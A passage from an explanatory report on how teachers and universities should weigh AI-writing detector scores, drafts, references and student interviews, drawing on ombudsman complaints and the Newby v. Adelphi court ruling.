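5. Hear the student, after sharing the score and everything else that counts against them. A teacher who only asks "Did you use Grammarly?" may get a "yes" that refers to a spelling check.
6. Decide on all the evidence, write down the reasons and leave any appeal to someone else. The worst mistake is to find against students because they could not prove their innocence.

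An instructor can ask a student about their work without accusing them. The University of Melbourne's *Advice for students regarding Turnitin and AI writing detection* tells students that a request to explain their work is not an allegation. *Canvas*, a University of Wisconsin–Superior help page, suggests meeting with the student before any misconduct process begins, and notes that the student may discover at the meeting that their writing software has AI functions they didn't know about.

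### Why a second detector is weak confirmation

Suppose two detectors each wrongly flag 1% of honest essays. If their errors are independent, both will wrongly flag the same essay in 1% × 1% = 0.01% of cases, or 1 in 10,000. But if the second detector repeats half of the first one's errors, the figure is 1% × 50% = 0.5%, or 50 in 10,000. Detectors can share many errors, as the seven tested on TOEFL essays in 2023 did, so a teacher shouldn't assume the lower figure.

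If the second detector also flags half of the honest essays that the first has flagged, its flag can at most double the odds of AI use, even if it catches every AI essay. If the two detectors' errors were independent, the second flag could multiply the odds by up to 100.

A good second detector may be more useful for clearing a student than for confirming a suspicion. If it flags 90% of the AI-written essays that the first detector flagged and 50% of the honest ones, a second flag multiplies the odds that an essay is AI-written by 1.8, while no second flag divides them by 5. If it flags only 60% of the AI-written essays and still 50% of the honest ones, neither result changes the odds much.

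The false-positive rate also depends on how the teacher combines the results. Acting only when both detectors flag an essay lowers the rate from 1% to 0.5%, but misses more AI writing. Acting when either detector flags it raises the rate to 1.5%. A teacher who tries one detector after another until one flags the essay is following the second rule, and each added detector raises the rate further.

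Running the same detector again is no better. Bowdoin College's *The Case Against AI Detectors* cites a 2025 study to support its claim that detectors often give the same text very different scores on repeated runs. When that happens, using the highest score only selects the most extreme error.

### Drafts and version history

Some writing programs save earlier versions of a document, so a teacher can see how the text developed. MIT's committee on AI in teaching recommends using these records as evidence of how a student worked (MIT, 2026). Its example is a student who finishes an assignment in a few minutes when it usually takes hours.

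Drafts can also clear a student. ABA Journal's *AI detection tools might not be the answer just yet* describes a law student accused of using AI for an appellate brief that had taken her eight weeks. Her adviser said that she had extensive documentation and feedback from her instructor, and that the school dismissed the case.

A version history can mislead in the same ways as a program's commit history, because an honest student may paste in their own text and another may retype a chatbot's. One of Mills's first-year students showed a document history in which he appeared to type an essay that was clearly not his own. Mills never learned whether the student had typed it or used an autotyper, a program that enters text gradually to imitate a person writing. The student admitted using AI only after realising that he would get no credit and that the college would run a detector if he appealed.

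Goldbach (2026), whose company sells software for checking how students write, argues in *Universities cannot grade AI-era writing from the final paper* that a sequence of drafts is the one thing a paraphrasing tool cannot fake. That may be true of paraphrasing tools, but *AI Detection and Accountability*, a guide for university teachers, warns that autotypers can simulate a writing process. A history with abandoned arguments and reordered paragraphs is better evidence that a student wrote the text than one in which the final version appears from top to bottom, though some people write straight through.

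A missing history is stronger evidence of AI use if the teacher asked students in advance to keep one. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the teacher told everyone to keep a history, and 95% of honest students can produce it but only 50% of AI users can. A missing history then multiplies the odds of AI use by 10. If nobody mentioned it beforehand, perhaps 40% of honest students and 20% of AI users could produce one, and a missing history would multiply the odds by only 1.3. The request should therefore come with the assignment, although the University of Kentucky warns that documenting the process can distract students from the work itself.

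### Earlier writing and invented references

A teacher may notice that an essay doesn't sound like the student's earlier work. This comparison has the same weaknesses as it does for code, and the student may also have worked with a tutor or spent longer on this essay. It is most useful when the earlier work is of the same kind. A timed, handwritten paragraph, for example, is a poor guide to how someone writes after three drafts.

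The Office of the Independent Adjudicator (OIA), the ombudsman for university students in England and Wales, has published summaries of complaints about AI. One of them, *AI and academic misconduct*, describes a disciplinary panel that compared an autistic student's essay with the student's other work and gave it a mark of zero. The panel had not shown the student some of the evidence it relied on, nor had it properly considered the student's planning and notes. The OIA upheld the complaint, and the university then reconsidered the case and found no misconduct.

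References to works that don't exist are stronger evidence, because chatbots are known to make them up. A teacher can also check them, and the student can respond. A wrong year or a misspelt author can be a copying error, but a nonexistent article with a plausible title, attributed to a real journal, is much harder to explain. Even then, the student may have written the essay and used a chatbot only to find or format the sources. That might break a different rule or justify a lower mark for poor referencing, but it doesn't show that a model wrote the prose.

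In another case the OIA reviewed, a university relied heavily on false references in a postgraduate's essay as evidence. The student said they had recorded the references wrongly while handling many sources, and supplied the correct sources and earlier versions of the essay. The university may have had good reasons to disbelieve this, but it never explained them. It offered to reconsider the case, and the student accepted.

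### Asking the student to explain the work

Students who wrote an essay can usually say why they chose its argument and what they left out. But a student who submitted a chatbot's essay can study it before the meeting, and an honest student can forget details or freeze. Goldbach objects that oral assessment favours people who think quickly and speak comfortably over those who think slowly and write well. A student with a language-processing disorder could do badly for reasons unrelated to authorship.

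The OIA upheld a complaint from an international student whose university had relied on a viva, an oral examination, after a Turnitin flag. The student said a long delay since submission had affected their recall. The university had shared none of its evidence before the viva. The examiners tested knowledge of the subject without asking how the student had worked on the assignment, but a student who knows little about a subject can still have written a weak essay about it.

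Panels also need an accurate record. In another complaint, the panel claimed that the student had admitted during a viva to using AI to translate and paraphrase texts. The OIA checked the transcript and found that the student, whose first language was not English, had talked about using Google to find synonyms. The university had also not asked for notes and drafts, although its own procedures required it to. The OIA did accept a separate finding of collusion, because another person had given the student more help than the proofreading policy allowed. Evidence of a human tutor can therefore explain an essay's style but also point to collusion.

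The OIA reviews few complaints about AI, and all come from dissatisfied students, so these cases don't show how often universities get such decisions wrong.

### Reaching a decision

Many universities decide misconduct cases on the balance of probabilities, that is, on whether a breach is more likely than not. When AI use is common and the false-positive rate is low, well over half of a detector's flags on wholly human or wholly AI essays can be right. The *Advisory* from Mount Royal University in Canada therefore goes too far when it argues that a detector's score cannot meet this standard. A better objection is that a teacher seldom knows the false-positive rate for a particular student's kind of writing, and the score does not show whether the student used AI in a way the rules forbid.

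Other evidence can raise or lower the odds that a student used AI. Suppose those odds are 4.5 to 1, or 82%, after a detector flags an essay. If the student then produces drafts showing two weeks of development, and 60% of honest students but only 6% of AI users could do the same, the odds fall to 0.45 to 1, or 31%. If the teacher instead finds that the essay cites three articles that don't exist, and such citations occur in 20% of AI essays and 1% of honest ones, the odds rise to 90 to 1, or 99%. Nobody has good figures for real drafts or references, so a panel can't do this calculation exactly, but it can still ask how often honest students and AI users would each produce the same evidence.

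The penalty needs its own justification. The OIA regards an educational response to minor or first offences as good practice. Mills asks students who cannot discuss their essays to rewrite them, and gives the benefit of the doubt to those who discuss the work, show their process and deny using AI. This approach lets some AI use through, but a wrong decision harms an honest student much less than a formal finding would.

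### Newby v. Adelphi University

Adelphi University, in New York, skipped several of these steps in a case that ended in court. The facts come from Judge Randy Sue Marber's decision in *Matter of Newby v Adelphi Univ* (Marber, 2026). Marber sits on the state's Supreme Court in Nassau County, a trial court despite its name.

Orion Newby, who is autistic, started at Adelphi in August 2024 and joined Bridges, its support programme for students with autism and related conditions. On 7 November he submitted an essay for a world history course after working on it with a Bridges tutor. The professor, Micah Oelze, gave it a zero, and the two met on 20 November. According to Newsday, they disagree about what Newby said there. Oelze said that Newby admitted using Grammarly, while Newby said that his help with grammar came from a tutor.

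The same day, Oelze reported him for a violation. Turnitin had scored the essay at 100%, and Oelze added that it "does not carry the voice that I associate with Orion". Newby denied using AI and cited results from two other detectors, Grammarly's and ZeroGPT. His parents had run both, and each put the chance of AI writing at 0%.

On 3 December Michael LaCombe, the university's academic integrity officer, notified Newby that Oelze had found him responsible and that he must attend a plagiarism workshop. Oelze emailed Newby the next day to say that he had expected LaCombe's team to reach its own decision, and advised Newby to tell them that he disagreed. Newby appealed on 5 December. Two days later LaCombe himself rejected the appeal, writing that a group of faculty had found the evidence sufficient. Adelphi called the penalty "nondisciplinary", but a second offence could have led to suspension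 or expulsion. Newby sued in July 2025, and his family told Newsday that the case cost them six figures.

A New York court reviewing a private university's discipline does not retry the accusation. It asks whether the university acted arbitrarily or failed to follow its own rules in substance. On 28 January 2026 Marber ruled for Newby and gave several reasons:

- Oelze's email undermined the strength and substance of the accusation.
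- Adelphi had not let Newby consult an adviser of his choice, although its code of conduct gave students that right.
- LaCombe had not considered the results from the other two detectors.
- LaCombe had issued the original decision and then ruled on the appeal, which deprived Newby of a meaningful one.

She called the finding and the rejection of the appeal "without valid basis and devoid of reason", annulled both and ordered Adelphi to clear his record. She did not grant the tuition refund he had also asked for.

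Marber did not rule on who wrote the essay or on whether Turnitin's detector is reliable. CBS News' *Adelphi student Orion Newby sues over AI plagiarism accusation and wins* wrongly reports that the court found Newby had not used AI. Plagiarism Today's *Adelphi Student Wins AI Plagiarism Lawsuit* (2026) attributes the phrase "completely false" to the judge, but Newsday says Newby used it to describe the allegation.

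The reasons vary in strength. In the passages Marber quotes, Oelze is surprised by the procedure but does not withdraw his opinion of the essay, so the email seems weak support for calling the accusation groundless. The faults in the procedure don't depend on the email. The two favourable detector results were also weak evidence, since a detector can easily miss AI text. Adelphi could have given them little weight, but it had to consider them.

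Adelphi could probably have obtained better evidence. Plagiarism Today suggests interviewing the tutors and examining the files Newby used to write the essay. A tutor who had seen the essay at several stages could have described how it developed and how much of the wording came from the sessions. LCW's *Court Rules That University Must Expunge Record For Student* (2026), a law firm's summary, draws the simpler lesson that someone who took no part in the original decision should hear the appeal.

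Courts don't always side with the student. Steptoe, another law firm, contrasts the case with *Yang v. Neprash*, which a federal court in Minnesota decided in October 2025. The University of Minnesota had expelled a doctoral student for allegedly using AI in an exam. The evidence was that his answers didn't match his earlier writing style and contained ideas the class hadn't covered. Such evidence can mislead as badly as a detector can, but the court dismissed his complaint because he had received detailed notice, an advocate, a full chance to present evidence and an appeal.

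### Keeping detectors or switching them off

Turnitin tells teachers that its score should not be the sole basis for action against a student. Several universities have made this a rule. The University at Buffalo told the ABA Journal that instructors must have additional evidence of unauthorised AI use. The University of Wisconsin–Whitewater requires multiple forms of evidence and treats the score as one data point (UW-Whitewater, 2026). Such rules work only if the additional evidence is more than the teacher's reaction to the same wording that raised the score.

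Other institutions reject detectors altogether. According to Tom's Guide's *A major university just banned AI detectors*, Indiana University's Kelley School of Business approves none of them and calls them "highly unreliable". That fits many tools and most results on short answers, but not the best products on long, unedited prose. The University of Kentucky makes a more careful case, accepting that some detectors may work well on unmodified AI text but arguing that education needs a higher standard because of what universities owe their students. It also worries about sending student work to outside companies, and about teachers trusting a number because a machine produced it.

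MIT's committee likewise advises against relying on detectors. It expects an arms race between detectors and humanisers, and thinks detectors are unlikely to notice when a student uses AI to edit a section. Pangram's results on edited abstracts suggest that a detector can notice such editing, at least when it is heavy. The committee also reports that MIT's discipline committee does not consider a detector's output sufficient by itself.

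Mills opposed detectors for two years before adopting Turnitin as one signal among several. Mills teaches online courses whose students include working people and parents, and says there are fewer alternatives in such courses. In the syllabus, Mills tells students that the detector makes mistakes and that a flag may lead to a meeting. This seems a reasonable use of an imperfect tool if the teacher has time for the meetings, but many teachers with 200 students and 30 flags would not.

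Not using detectors also has drawbacks. Without the prospect of a detector, Mills's student with the typed history might have received an A for an essay he had not written. Jim Samuel, who researches AI at Rutgers University, told Newsday that it would be "very counterproductive" if students came to believe they could get top grades that way. Honest students would then compete with work that nobody had checked, and employers would have less reason to trust their degrees. Teachers without the software can still suspect students, but they have to rely on their own judgement of style, which was often wrong in the tests on school essays and beginners' programs.

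Detectors can also affect students who are never flagged. MIT's committee found that students fear false accusations, and argues that even a low false-positive rate can make them anxious. Plagiarism Today advises students to avoid AI even for polishing and to record themselves writing. A student who follows that advice may give up help that the course allows. In an anonymous survey of Mills's class, one student found detection helpful but "sometimes difficult" because it had flagged words the student had written. No student in the survey opposed detection, though they all knew that Mills used it. These reports of worry and caution don't establish how many honest students change their wording to avoid a flag.

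Supervised assessment avoids much of the problem. The University of Kentucky calls direct observation the only concrete way to verify whether a student used AI. But an hour-long exam can't test whether a student can research a question for a month and revise an argument. MIT's committee warns that giving more weight to exams would reduce students' incentive to work on long, difficult assignments. It prefers oral exams, portfolios and homework followed by a conversation in class, and accepts that these will require more teaching assistants, more class time and perhaps smaller classes.
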